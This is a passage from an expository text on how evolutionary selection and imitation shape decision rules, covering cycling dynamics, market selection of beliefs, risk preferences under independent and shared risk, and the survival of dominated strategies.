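A population can reach consensus on a bad rule. Urbano and Wang apply the model to people who trade insurance and hold different beliefs about their future income. Someone who overestimates the chance of a high income does better than others when income is high and worse when it isn't. Suppose the true chance is 60% and people believe it is 50%, 60% or 90%. The population converges on 90%, because high income is the more common outcome and the most optimistic people do best when it occurs. If the true chance were 40%, the same population would converge on 50%.

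The rule a population converges on also depends on whom agents compare themselves with. In one of Urbano and Wang's examples, rule α scores 0, 3 and 4 in three equally common contexts, while rule β scores 5, 1 and 2. Agents who compare themselves only with peers in the same context converge on α, which scores higher in two of the three contexts. If agents instead copy anyone with a higher score, regardless of context, they converge on β, which scores higher in five of the nine possible pairings of an α score with a β score.

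Copying in proportion to the gap within each context again favours the option with the highest average, which removes the cycles, but the result now depends on the scale used to measure achievement. In the insurance model, if achievement is the ratio of believed to true probability, all beliefs have the same average and their shares of the population don't change. If it is the logarithm of that ratio, the true belief wins. Copying whoever did better gives the same outcome on both scales, but it can produce cycles.

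How often cycles arise depends on the table W. For elections, Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner exists 98% of the time with three alternatives, but only 59% with fifty. Contexts may not resemble voters, but cycles are probably more common among copying agents too when there are more options.

### An outward spiral

Urbano and Wang give an example with three rules and three contexts, with σ = 0.24.

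| Context | Frequency | Ranking of the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5/12 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2, 3, 1 |

Rule 1 does better than rule 2 in contexts 1 and 2, so W12 = 0.24 × (5/12 + 1/3 − 1/4) = 0.12. Similarly, W23 = 0.04 and W31 = 0.08. All three are positive, so rule 1 beats rule 2, rule 2 beats rule 3, and rule 3 beats rule 1. The median condition fails because whichever context is placed in the middle ranks some pair of rules opposite to the other two contexts.

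At the rest point, each rule's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 add up to 0.24, so the shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Rule 1 then gains 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04 from rule 2 and loses 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.04 to rule 3, so its share stays constant.

In continuous time the population would circle this point. In rounds it moves away from it. The whole population responds to the shares at the start of the round, and by the end of the round those shares are out of date. It is like walking around a circular track in straight steps, each along the tangent, so that every step ends slightly outside the circle. The overshoot depends on how much the population changes per round. For small loops around the rest point, linearizing the equation gives:

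| σ | Rounds per loop | Increase in distance from the rest point per loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 68% |
| 0.24 | 157 | 13% |
| 0.024 | 1,571 | 1.3% |

Urbano and Wang prove that if a population starts with all three rules in use, anywhere except the rest point, it spirals outward until it spends most of its time close to consensus on a single rule. That rule changes from 3 to 2 to 1, then back to 3. Someone who observed the population during only one of these periods could easily mistake the near-consensus for convergence.

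The visits also get longer. Near consensus on rule 1, rule 3 grows by 8% a round while rule 2 shrinks by 12%. A share that shrinks by 12% a round needs more rounds of 12% growth to recover than it spent shrinking, and the same holds for the other margins. In this example, each loop eventually takes about 27% longer than the one before. The latest visit therefore always makes up a sizeable part of the time so far, and even the time average never settles, with rule 3's swinging between about 47% and 53%.

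This last result depends on the update formula as well as on the rounds. *On incremental deployability* (2018) considers rock-paper-scissors under Hedge, a learning algorithm that multiplies each share by an exponential of its payoff and then rescales the shares. The population again moves away from the equal mix, but its average over time converges to that mix. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three models of population change that all become the replicator equation as the time step shrinks, and finds that they behave very differently in discrete time, even in simple games. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) examines chaos, an even less predictable outcome, both under imitation and under rules that let agents adopt strategies nobody around them uses. So knowing that a copying process approximates the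 replicator equation is not enough to predict where it ends up.

### Small populations and random changes

In Urbano and Wang's model, an option's share can become tiny but never reaches zero. In a population of a thousand agents, however, an option with a share well below one in a thousand has no users and is permanently lost. Without some source of new variety, a finite population ends up with one option. When there is a cycle, which option remains depends on chance, so a population of A-, B- and C-users might agree on B forever merely because the last A-user happened to switch.

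Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, found that rare random changes prevent this. Their model is an urn of N balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and relabels the one she likes less to match the other. With a small probability r, the mutation rate, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label instead. If the balls stand for agents and the labels for their opinions, the model describes copying with occasional mutation, where one opinion defeats another with a fixed probability when two agents meet.

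Brandl and Brandt proved that if r is small enough, and N is large enough for that r, the shares stay arbitrarily close to a maximal lottery for an arbitrarily large fraction of the rounds. This result is weaker than convergence, because the shares keep fluctuating and occasionally stray. But it applies to the shares themselves, not only to their average.

Mutation pulls the population toward equal use of all options, which turns the closed loops into inward spirals. If A-, B- and C-users also pick an option at random at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, each small loop leaves the population at about 38% of its previous distance from the equal mix. Brandl and Brandt show that in continuous time, any positive mutation rate makes the population converge to a single mix, which approaches a maximal lottery as the rate goes to zero.

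An urn with many balls resembles continuous time because each round changes at most one label, so the population hardly changes between meetings. When all agents revise at once, mutation must also outweigh the overshoot. In the three-rule example, mutation is strong enough to do this near the rest point if more than about 0.08% of agents pick a random rule each round.

Brandl and Brandt ran simulations for three sets of voter preferences.

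| Preferences | Balls | Rounds | Mutation rate | Starting state | Maximal lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three options, one a Condorcet winner | 50 | 1,000 | 0.02 | Almost equal shares | All on the winner |
| Three options in a cycle | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.04 | All balls on option 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Four options, no Condorcet winner | 50,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01 | Equal shares | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2, 0 |

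In the run with a Condorcet winner, at least 90% of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 on. By round 177, only 160 of the 900 voters had made a comparison. In the run with a three-way cycle, the shares approached the equal mix and stayed near it most of the time. This took a much larger urn and far more rounds, so a population may need to be large and go through many rounds before its state resembles the maximal lottery.

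Lowering the mutation rate doesn't always help. If it is too low for the size of the urn, all the balls end up with the same label and keep it for a long time. Eventually a mutation introduces another label, and one label, possibly a different one, again spreads to all the balls. Brandl and Brandt make a related point about ecological simulations by Allesina and Levine, in which up to 25,000 individuals of competing species oscillated around the equilibrium. The model has no mutation, so all but one species would have died out if the simulations had run long enough.

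Brandl and Brandt note that if the process instead adds a new ball with the winning label and leaves the losing ball unchanged, neither the shares nor their average converges unless there is a Condorcet winner.

The next table compares the main processes. "Cycle" refers to three options that beat each other in a circle.

| Copying process | With a Condorcet winner | State in a cycle | Time average in a cycle |
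| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous time, very large population | Settles on the winner | Loops forever | Settles at the maximal lottery |
| Rounds in which everyone may revise, very large population | Settles on the winner | Spirals out to near-consensus on each option in turn | Does not settle in the three-rule example; settles under Hedge |
| Continuous time with mutation, very large population | Settles near the winner | Settles near the maximal lottery | Settles at the same point as the state |
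| Large urn with rare mutation | Stays near the winner most of the time | Stays near the maximal lottery most of the time | Settles near the maximal lottery |
| Finite population without mutation | Settles on one option, usually the winner | Settles on one option, by chance | Settles on the same option |

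## Selection by survival, growth and wealth

Free copying can cycle between options because an option's success depends on which option it meets. A success criterion can prevent this by scoring each rule independently of the others. Suppose the users of rule i multiply at a constant rate g_i, through offspring, reinvested profits or winnings. The logarithm of the ratio of i's share to j's then changes by g_i − g_j per unit of time, so the rule in use with the highest rate takes over. Three rules cannot outgrow each other in a circle, because their growth rates can be ranked.

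Selection by growth therefore ranks whole rules transitively, regardless of what the agents want or know. But the axioms concern choices between prospects, and each rule determines many such choices. The fastest-growing rule may still lead an agent to choices that no utility function over its own results could reproduce.

### Firms that survive without maximizing

Economists first used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that nobody can follow profit maximization as a rule when outcomes are uncertain, because each action has a range of possible profits. He then asked what competition could do if firms had no foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving.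 If the stations are moved to another road, the traffic appears there instead, even though no traveller has changed route.

Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), concluding that economists may treat surviving firms as if they maximized expected returns. He argued that a firm may act from habit or by chance, but if its behaviour happens to match what a maximizer would do, it prospers and gains the resources to expand. Otherwise it loses resources.

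Alchian had made a weaker claim. In his account, firms survive by making positive profits, which only requires being better than their actual competitors, even if none of them does as well as it could.

Survival can also result from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, so a firm's long life proves little unless we know how many firms started.

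In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), the economist Sidney Winter objected to the selection argument because profits come from particular actions, while competition can only spread rules for choosing actions, and only if successful firms keep their rules as they expand. Suppose firms that charge a high price grow by 10% a year and firms that charge a low price don't grow, but every firm tosses a coin each year to set its price. The firms that charged the high price grow, but about half of them charge the low price the next year. However long this continues, firms charging the high price have only about half of the market's capacity each year.

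Alchian partly anticipated this. He treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, because it would let successful practices persist, and innovation as the counterpart of mutation. He also wrote that success selects from the actions firms have tried, much as the replicator equation cannot spread a rule that nobody uses. But even a rule that persists is tested only under the conditions that arise. The travellers still driving out of Chicago, for example, have not shown how they would choose a road if they could see the petrol stations.

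### Maximizing the chance of survival

Selection is more closely linked to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms when each consequence carries a definite chance of survival. Starting from this assumption, Karni and Schmeidler (1986) derived expected utility in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*.

The core of the argument is short. Let s(c) be the probability that an agent survives after receiving consequence c, and let a prospect give c with probability p_c. The agent's overall chance of survival is then

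Σ_c p_c s(c)

This is the formula for expected utility, with s in place of u. An agent that always takes the prospect with the best chance of survival therefore satisfies all four axioms. Independence holds because mixing two prospects with the same third prospect adds the same amount to both chances of survival and shrinks the difference between them without reversing it. The utilities here also have a physical meaning, as chances of survival, unlike those in the traveller's ranking of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

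The argument holds only if s stays fixed, and for most organisms s changes. Suppose an animal can choose between 4 units of food for certain and a coin flip for 8 or nothing. If it needs 3 units to survive the night, the sure option is safe and the gamble kills it half the time. If it needs 6, only the gamble gives it any chance. An animal that picks the option with the better chance of survival maximizes expected utility in both cases, but with a different utility function in each.

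*Foraging in a non-foraging task* (2024) makes the same point with simulated choices in which a participant had to earn a minimum number of points to "survive" a set of trials. As the environment became poorer and the required number rose, the best attitude to risk shifted toward accepting gambles. A participant who only wanted the highest average score did best by staying neutral toward risk throughout. Someone who pooled choices from rich and poor environments might call a participant trying to survive inconsistent, even though its goal was survival in both.

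### Betting and the growth of wealth

An investor's gains multiply from one period to the next, so the highest average return does not always produce the most wealth. Suppose each season is wet with probability 0.6 and dry otherwise, and a market sells one ticket that pays $1 if the season is wet and another that pays $1 if it is dry. One investor always puts 60% of her wealth on wet and 40% on dry, while another splits his evenly. Both reinvest everything and pay the same prices.

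If a wet ticket costs q, a wet season multiplies the first investor's wealth by 0.6/q and the second's by 0.5/q. The price cancels when we compare them. Her wealth relative to his rises by 20% in a wet season and falls by 20% in a dry one, so its logarithm grows on average by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

or about 2% a period. This is the relative entropy of the 60/40 split with respect to the 50/50 split, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. When the first set is the true probabilities, it is positive for every other split, so no investor who uses a different fixed split can keep up with the first one.

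Her advantage takes time to show. If they start equal and 60 of the first 100 seasons are wet, she ends up with 7.5 times as much as he does. But about 18% of the time, 100 seasons include too few wet ones and he is still ahead. After 1,000 seasons, the probability that he is ahead is below one in a thousand.

A third investor bets all her wealth on wet every season. When each ticket costs 50 cents, her expected wealth grows by 20% a season, against 4% for the 60/40 investor, but she loses everything in the first dry season. After ten seasons, she has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times her starting wealth, and otherwise has nothing.

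The investor who maximizes expected wealth has correct beliefs, and her goal makes her preferences coherent. Selection by wealth still eliminates her, while the investor with the 50/50 split survives much longer. This happens because, when wealth is repeatedly reinvested, selection favors a higher expected logarithm of wealth. An investor with correct beliefs who maximizes it bets exactly 60/40.

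Correct beliefs can even be a disadvantage for an investor whose attitude to risk is not logarithmic. Suppose an investor values wealth w at −1/w, which makes him more cautious than a logarithmic investor. If he knows that wet has probability 0.6, he bets about 55/45 at even prices. If he mistakenly believes the odds are 9 to 4 (about 69%), he bets 60/40 and his wealth grows faster. Growth depends on the bets he makes, so an overestimate that offsets his caution can help him.

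Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of competition in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). When all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, the fittest rule is to bet according to the true probabilities, as a logarithmic investor with correct beliefs would. They concluded that a rule can be rational without being fit, or fit without being rational. This weakens Friedman's argument if "rational" means maximizing some expected utility, since the market in this model favours one utility function and can drive out investors with another.

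### What complete markets select

The result changes when traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Blume and Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), showed that, under several assumptions, traders with accurate beliefs then win whatever their attitudes to risk.

- Markets are complete, so traders can buy or sell a claim on any event at any future date.
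- The total endowment, meaning the goods available to everyone in a period, stays within fixed bounds.
- Traders discount the future equally.
- Each trader maximizes expected utility, and marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The proof compares two traders after the same history of wet and dry seasons. Let π_i be the probability that trader i originally gave to that history, and c_i her consumption once it has happened. Each trader buys claims until the discounted, probability-weighted marginal utility of consumption is proportional to its price. Dividing one trader's condition by the other's removes the price and the discount factor:

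u_1'(c_1) / u_2'(c_2) = constant × π_2 / π_1

If the first trader believes 60/40 and the second 50/50, the right side shrinks on average by about 2% a season, as in the betting example. The first trader cannot consume more than the economy provides, so her marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The second trader's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, and his consumption goes to zero.

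Risk aversion affects only how fast the second trader's consumption shrinks. If marginal utility is c^−γ, where c is consumption and a higher γ means more risk aversion, the second trader's consumption eventually falls by about 2%/γ a season. With γ = 4, it falls by about 0.5% a season, so a cautious trader with wrong beliefs lasts longer, but its consumption still shrinks toward zero.

When traders discount the future differently, saving more can matter more than forecasting accurately. For independent seasons like these, Blume and Easley's survival index is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs. An accurate trader who values next season's utility at 95% of this season's scores −0.051. A 50/50 trader who values it at 98% scores −0.040, so he eventually holds almost all the wealth despite his worse forecasts.

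The result also depends on the economy being bounded and markets being complete. Suppose two traders have the same accurate beliefs and discount factor, but one has γ = 1 and the other γ = 2. The second trader's consumption is then proportional to the square root of the first's. Both survive in a bounded economy, but if the economy grows without limit, the second trader's share of it tends to zero. Blume and Easley also showed that traders with wrong beliefs can displace accurate ones when markets are incomplete. For example, a trader who is too optimistic about the only available investment may save more as a result and grow richer.

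These theorems support Friedman's claim about forecasts better than his claim about rationality. All the traders satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms from the start, so the market selects only among their beliefs and saving rates. It does not create coherent preferences or favour one attitude to risk over another under the stated assumptions. The outcome also depends on how success spreads. With the same 60% chance, Urbano and Wang's imitators converged on a belief of 90%, whereas an investor who bet 90/10 would lose about 27% of her wealth relative to the 60/40 investor in a typical season.

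### Independent and shared risks

Investors who make the same bet win and lose together, but animals that follow the same rule may succeed or fail independently. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that this difference matters a great deal.

If one type always leaves 2 offspring and another leaves 1 or 3.5 with equal chance, which type grows faster depends on whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent, as when each animal may or may not meet a predator, about half of a large risky population does well every year. The risky type then multiplies by about 2.25 a year, its mean, and outgrows the safe type. If the risk is shared, as with a harsh winter, the whole risky type multiplies by 1 in a bad year and by 3.5 in a good one. Over one year of each kind it multiplies by 3.5 in total, or by √3.5 ≈ 1.87 per year. This geometric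 mean is below 2, so the risky type grows more slowly than the safe type.

| Generations | Share of risky type, independent risks | Share of risky type, shared risk, half the years good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 34% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 3.4% |

In the last column, the risky type still has more expected descendants, but almost all of that expectation comes from improbable runs of good years, just as the all-in investor's came from improbable runs of wet seasons.

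When both kinds of risk are present, selection favours the type with the highest value of

Σ_s p(s) ln r(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of environment s, and r(s) is the type's mean number of offspring in it. Independent risks average out in r(s) before the logarithm is applied, but shared risks do not. Robson therefore found that the favoured type is less averse to independent risk than to shared risk.

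This contradicts expected utility if the prizes are only an individual's own offspring. A single animal offered "1 or 3.5 with equal chance" faces the same prospect however its neighbours fare, yet selection ranks that prospect above a sure 2 in one case and below it in the other.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, discusses a sharper example from Robson. Under option A, either everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1, with equal probability. Under option B, each individual independently leaves 8.5 or 1, with equal probability. An individual who cares only about its own offspring should choose A, since 9 is better than 8.5 and the odds are the same. But selection favours those who choose B, because their numbers reliably multiply by 4.75 each generation, while the geometric mean for A is 3. This also violates the independence axiom, because selection favours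 a sure 9 over a sure 8.5, but the preference reverses when each is mixed evenly with 1.

Expected utility works if all risks are independent, with the utility of n offspring being n, for example, or if all risks are shared, where it can be ln n, as Okasha points out. It runs into problems when the same agents face both kinds of risk.

#### Relative offspring

Okasha reports a reply by Philip Curry, who built on work by the biologist Alan Grafen. If agents care about their number of offspring divided by the population's average, instead of the number itself, fitness-maximizing choices again maximize an expectation, and the axioms hold. Robson and Curry agree on which type wins but describe the prizes differently.

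The example with 2, 1 and 3.5 shows how the reply works and where it needs care. When the risk is shared, a type whose members each take the gamble with probability one third does better than either pure type. It averages 5/3 offspring in bad years and 5/2 in good years, which gives a geometric mean of 2.04. Biologists call this kind of randomizing bet-hedging. In a population made up of this type, the two choices compare as follows.

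| Choice | Offspring relative to average, bad year | Offspring relative to average, good year | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 or 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 |

An agent that maximized its expected relative offspring would be indifferent, so it could randomize as the winning type does. But a few risk-takers in a population of the safe type would have either 0.5 or 1.75 times the average number of offspring, and their share would shrink even though the mean of those figures is 1.125. Expected relative offspring works as a utility function only when the population average is that of the type that eventually wins, and it depends on what other agents do.

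The same adjustment can be made to the probabilities instead. In the bet-hedging population, the two choices are equally good in absolute numbers if a bad year is assigned a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* (2020) describes organisms in fluctuating environments as pessimists who give bad outcomes more weight than their true probability.

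Okasha doubts that evolution often produces creatures that care about relative offspring. Such a creature would have to keep track of how everyone else is doing, which is probably impossible for most organisms. Evolution might instead produce creatures that want offspring, food and sex in absolute terms, and these would sometimes violate the axioms. He also cites experiments in which rats violated independence much as people do. This is weak support because, as he acknowledges, nobody has shown that these violations have an evolutionary rationale.

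The conflict also depends on the form shared risk takes. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) models a population in continuous time and separates environmental changes that alter birth and death rates from disasters that kill part of the population at once. The environmental changes enter the evolutionary criterion as ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, because the logarithm of population size changes by the average growth rate over time. Averages over individuals and over environments therefore combine in the same way. This means Robson's result relies partly on a whole generation reproducing in one step.

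### Foragers that seem to choose in a circle

Robson's examples violate independence. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) found that fitness-maximizing decisions can also appear to violate transitivity. In their model, an animal's expectations about the future depend on all its available options, including those it does not currently choose, because an unchosen option can insure the animal against a run of bad luck.

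A simpler, invented forager shows how insurance can produce a cycle. It needs 2 units of food within two days and can hide safely once it has them. There are three places to feed:

- A gives 1 unit a day, with a 10% risk each day that a predator kills the forager.
- B has no predators and gives 2 units half the time, otherwise nothing.
- C always gives 2 units, with a 15% risk of death.

The forager finds only two of these places, the same two on both days. Its chance of survival depends on where it goes on day one, assuming it makes the best choice on day two.

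| Places available | Survival if it starts with the first | Survival if it starts with the second | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 81% | 75% | A |
| B, C | 92.5% | 85% | B |
| C, A | 85% | 81% | C |

The forager chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. B is a good first choice when C is available, because a forager that finds nothing at B can go to C the next day. But B is a poor first choice when the only alternative is A, because A cannot provide 2 units in a single day.

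The usual reply is that the cycle comes from misdescribing the options, since "B today, with C in reserve" and "B today, with only A in reserve" are different prospects. If the options are whole two-day plans, the forager ranks them by its chance of survival, a single number, and this ranking satisfies all the axioms, as Karni and Schmeidler's argument implies. Jacobs makes a similar point about people with an example from Amartya Sen. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines if the offer is tea or cocaine, because he learns something about the acquaintance from the extra option.

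Time can have the same effect as insurance. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, which reports later work by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston, gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. To put numbers on it, suppose house A earns $16,000 in two months and house B earns $30,000 in four. B looks better if the developer has no work afterwards. But if other houses that earn $8,000 a month are always for sale, A followed by two months of work on those houses earns $32,000, so A is better.

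Redescribing the options can make any pattern of choices consistent, as with the buyer who compared cars on different qualities, so the reply needs some independent support. It has some in the forager's case, because what is available tomorrow changes the chance of survival, and because the reply implies a prediction. If all three places were always open on the second day, whichever two the forager found on the first, it would prefer B to C, C to A, and B to A.

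## Selection when payoffs depend on other agents

For the foragers and most of the gamblers above, success did not depend on what other agents did. When it does, growth rates change with the population state, so they no longer give a fixed ranking of the rules, and the population can cycle even under a success criterion. In game theory, an agent's rule for playing a game is called its strategy, and a strategy is strictly dominated if some particular alternative always earns more. Avoiding such strategies is the weakest test of rationality in games, so a more modest question is whether selection at least removes them.

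### Whether selection removes dominated strategies

The replicator equation passes this test, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose strategy i earns at least k more than strategy j in every population state, with k above zero. Then

d/dt ln(x_i / x_j) = payoff_i − payoff_j ≥ k

x_j / x_i ≤ (initial ratio) × e^(−kt)

so j's share goes to zero. This need not help anyone. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, while defecting does nothing. Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so cooperators fall from 99% to 1% of the population in about nine units of time. The average payoff falls from 0.99 to 0.01 along with them.

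In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (2011), Hofbauer and Sandholm credit Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang (1992) with extending this result to every imitation process in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates.

When only a mixture of strategies dominates j, faster growth for strategies with higher payoffs is not enough to guarantee that j disappears. The replicator equation still removes j, because the weighted average of the logarithms of the mixture's shares grows faster than ln x_j by at least some fixed amount. But this argument requires growth to be proportional to payoff, or at least not to flatten out as payoffs rise. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, called the general condition convex monotonicity. They showed that it guarantees the removal of all strictly dominated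 strategies, and that when growth rates depend only on current payoffs, any process that violates it lets some dominated strategy survive in some game.

When generations are separate, selection can preserve a strategy that is never the best reply. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scores 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0. A fourth strategy, D, scores 1.1 against each of the other three. An equal mix of those three averages 1.117 against each of them and also does better than D against D, so D is never the best reply, yet it survives from almost every starting point.

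Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the payoff, as it did for the investor who bet everything on wet seasons. Near the equal mix, the population overshoots and spirals outward by about 13% per generation. Once most agents use only one or two of the three strategies, the average payoff is at most 1.09, so D, which earns 1.1, grows. Another strategy earns more than D at that point, but hardly any agents use it.

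Either of two changes to the example would eliminate D. Dekel and Scotchmer showed that D dies out if agents can inherit mixed strategies, because agents who randomize almost equally among the other three strategies then always outgrow it. D also dies out if selection is slow enough, as Cabrales notes of such processes in general. Adding 30 to every payoff in the example would slow selection enough, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line when payoffs vary over such a small relative range.

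Dekel and Scotchmer found that giving agents more foresight can also fail to eliminate dominated strategies. In another example, some agents inherit a dominated strategy while others choose the best reply to the previous generation's population. The optimizers do not drive out the others, because the best reply to the last generation may not be the best reply to the current one.

#### Agents who can try unused strategies

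Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that dominated strategies can also survive in continuous time. Their theorem covers every process that meets four conditions:

- A small change in payoffs or shares changes the population's movement only slightly.
- Whenever the population is moving, growth rates correlate positively with payoffs.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- Away from equilibrium, if an unused strategy is a best reply, some agents take it up.

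Pure imitation breaks the last two conditions, because it can never introduce a strategy that nobody uses.

A strictly dominated strategy can survive in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −2, and agents can also play an exact copy of scissors, called the twin. Suppose agents pick a candidate from the full list of strategies and switch with a probability proportional to the gain in payoff. Agents who leave rock or paper then join scissors and the twin at the same rate, so the shares of these two become equal while the population as a whole keeps cycling. If the twin's payoff is then lowered slightly against every strategy, scissors strictly dominates it. But the twin is still much better than paper when paper is common and rock is rare, so agents keep switching to it.

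The twin can survive a fairly large penalty. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's numerical analysis of this process, its share still reaches 10% in every cycle with a penalty of 0.31, and 1% with a penalty of 0.66. Under a related process, in which agents compare a candidate's payoff with the population's average instead of with their own payoff, the corresponding penalties are only 0.14 and 0.22.

Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio of scissors to an exact twin never changes, so any penalty on the twin, however small, eventually eliminates it. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that this result is fragile. In a similar game, the twin survives under a process that is 90% replicator imitation and only 10% direct choice.

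All this depends on the population never settling. If it does settle, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a dominated strategy.

#### Imitators who ask more than one peer

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) found in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that pure imitation can preserve dominated strategies too, if agents choose whom to imitate in a slightly different way. In one of their examples, an agent who meets a peer with the same strategy tries once more to find one with a different strategy, then copies the peer it found with a probability proportional to that peer's payoff.

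Suppose strategy 1 always pays 10 and strategy 2 always pays 8. Users of strategy 2 find someone with strategy 1 at the rate x_1(1 + x_2), and the reverse happens at the rate x_2(1 + x_1). The two flows balance when

(1 + x_2) / (1 + x_1) = 8/10

which gives x_2 = 1/3. A third of the population therefore uses the worse strategy forever, although the population has settled and the game could hardly be simpler. Users of the common strategy search harder for something different, which gives the rare strategy an advantage. Strategy 2 survives as long as it pays more than half as much as strategy 1.

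The opposite bias is also possible. Suppose each agent asks two peers, keeps its strategy if either shares it, and otherwise considers copying one of them. With the same payoffs, strategy 2 takes over completely if it starts with more than 56% of the population.

These agents may seem an unfair test because they never compare a peer's payoff with their own, so even the successful ones keep switching strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat's main theorem covers imitators who do compare payoffs. Among those imitators, dominated strategies survive only when the population cycles, as in Hofbauer and Sandholm's games.

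### Copying the firm that earns most

Imitation can also pass the test for dominated strategies and still leave every agent with zero profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is the Nash equilibrium, since 4 is the most profitable output for a firm whose rival produces 4. Now suppose each firm copies whichever earned more last time, and occasionally tries a different output by mistake.

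| Outputs | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 12 and 15 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 5 and 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

A firm that raises its output from 4 to 5 reduces its own profit from 16 to 15, but it reduces its rival's to 12, so the rival copies it. Both firms receive the same price, which means the firm with the larger output earns more as long as the price is above cost. So only mistakes that raise output spread, until the price equals the cost.

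Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that this happens with any number of firms when mistakes are rare. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) explain that a firm producing the output at which price equals marginal cost has an advantage over every firm producing a different amount.

The firms end up behaving as if they took the price as given and maximized profit. In this example, they also behave as if each wanted the largest possible lead over the other. The difference in profits is (q_1 − q_2)(12 − q_1 − q_2), and firm 1 maximizes it by producing 6, whatever firm 2 does. A preference for being ahead is coherent, but it differs from a preference for higher profit, even though the firms look at profits when they decide whom to copy.

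Ding and colleagues study firms that can also change their rule, choosing between imitation and the best reply to the others' last outputs based on the average profit from each rule. When both firms produce 6, one that switches to best replies cuts its output to 3, which raises the price to 3. It earns 9 and its rival earns 18. But the rival's average profit from imitation also includes all the periods in which it earned nothing, so best replies may have the better record and the rival may adopt them, after which both firms move to 4. Ding and colleagues find that all firms eventually use the same rule, and that either rule can prevail. This is surprising because earlier work had found that imitators earn more than best repliers when the two coexist and neither changes its rule.

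### When preferences evolve and payoffs select them

So far, selection has acted directly on what agents do. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, it acts on preferences. Agents play a game according to their preferences, and their play determines their material payoffs, such as profit or offspring. Preferences that lead to higher material payoffs then spread. An agent's preferences may differ from its material payoffs, so researchers can use the model to study whether selection makes the two coincide.

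It often does not. *Interdependent Preference Formation* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) studies players who share a common resource, some of whom care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average. Its two-player example is the duopoly above in different units. One type of player maximizes profit, and the other maximizes its profit squared divided by the average profit. If each player knows the other's type and they reach an equilibrium, they earn the following profits:

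| Profit earned by | Against a profit maximizer | Against a relative-profit type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit maximizer | 16 | 12.4 |
| Relative-profit type | 17.5 | 13.5 |

The relative-profit type earns more against either opponent because the opponent knows it will produce a lot and so produces less. Wanting profit is therefore a strictly dominated trait in this contest, and by the two-line argument, selection eliminates it in a large population of randomly paired players. Average profit falls from 16 to 13.5 as the trait disappears. Koçkesen and colleagues proved that in every such common-resource game, players who care about relative payoffs earn more than those who don't. They add that Friedman's argument still holds under perfect competition, because no firm there can affect another's payoff.

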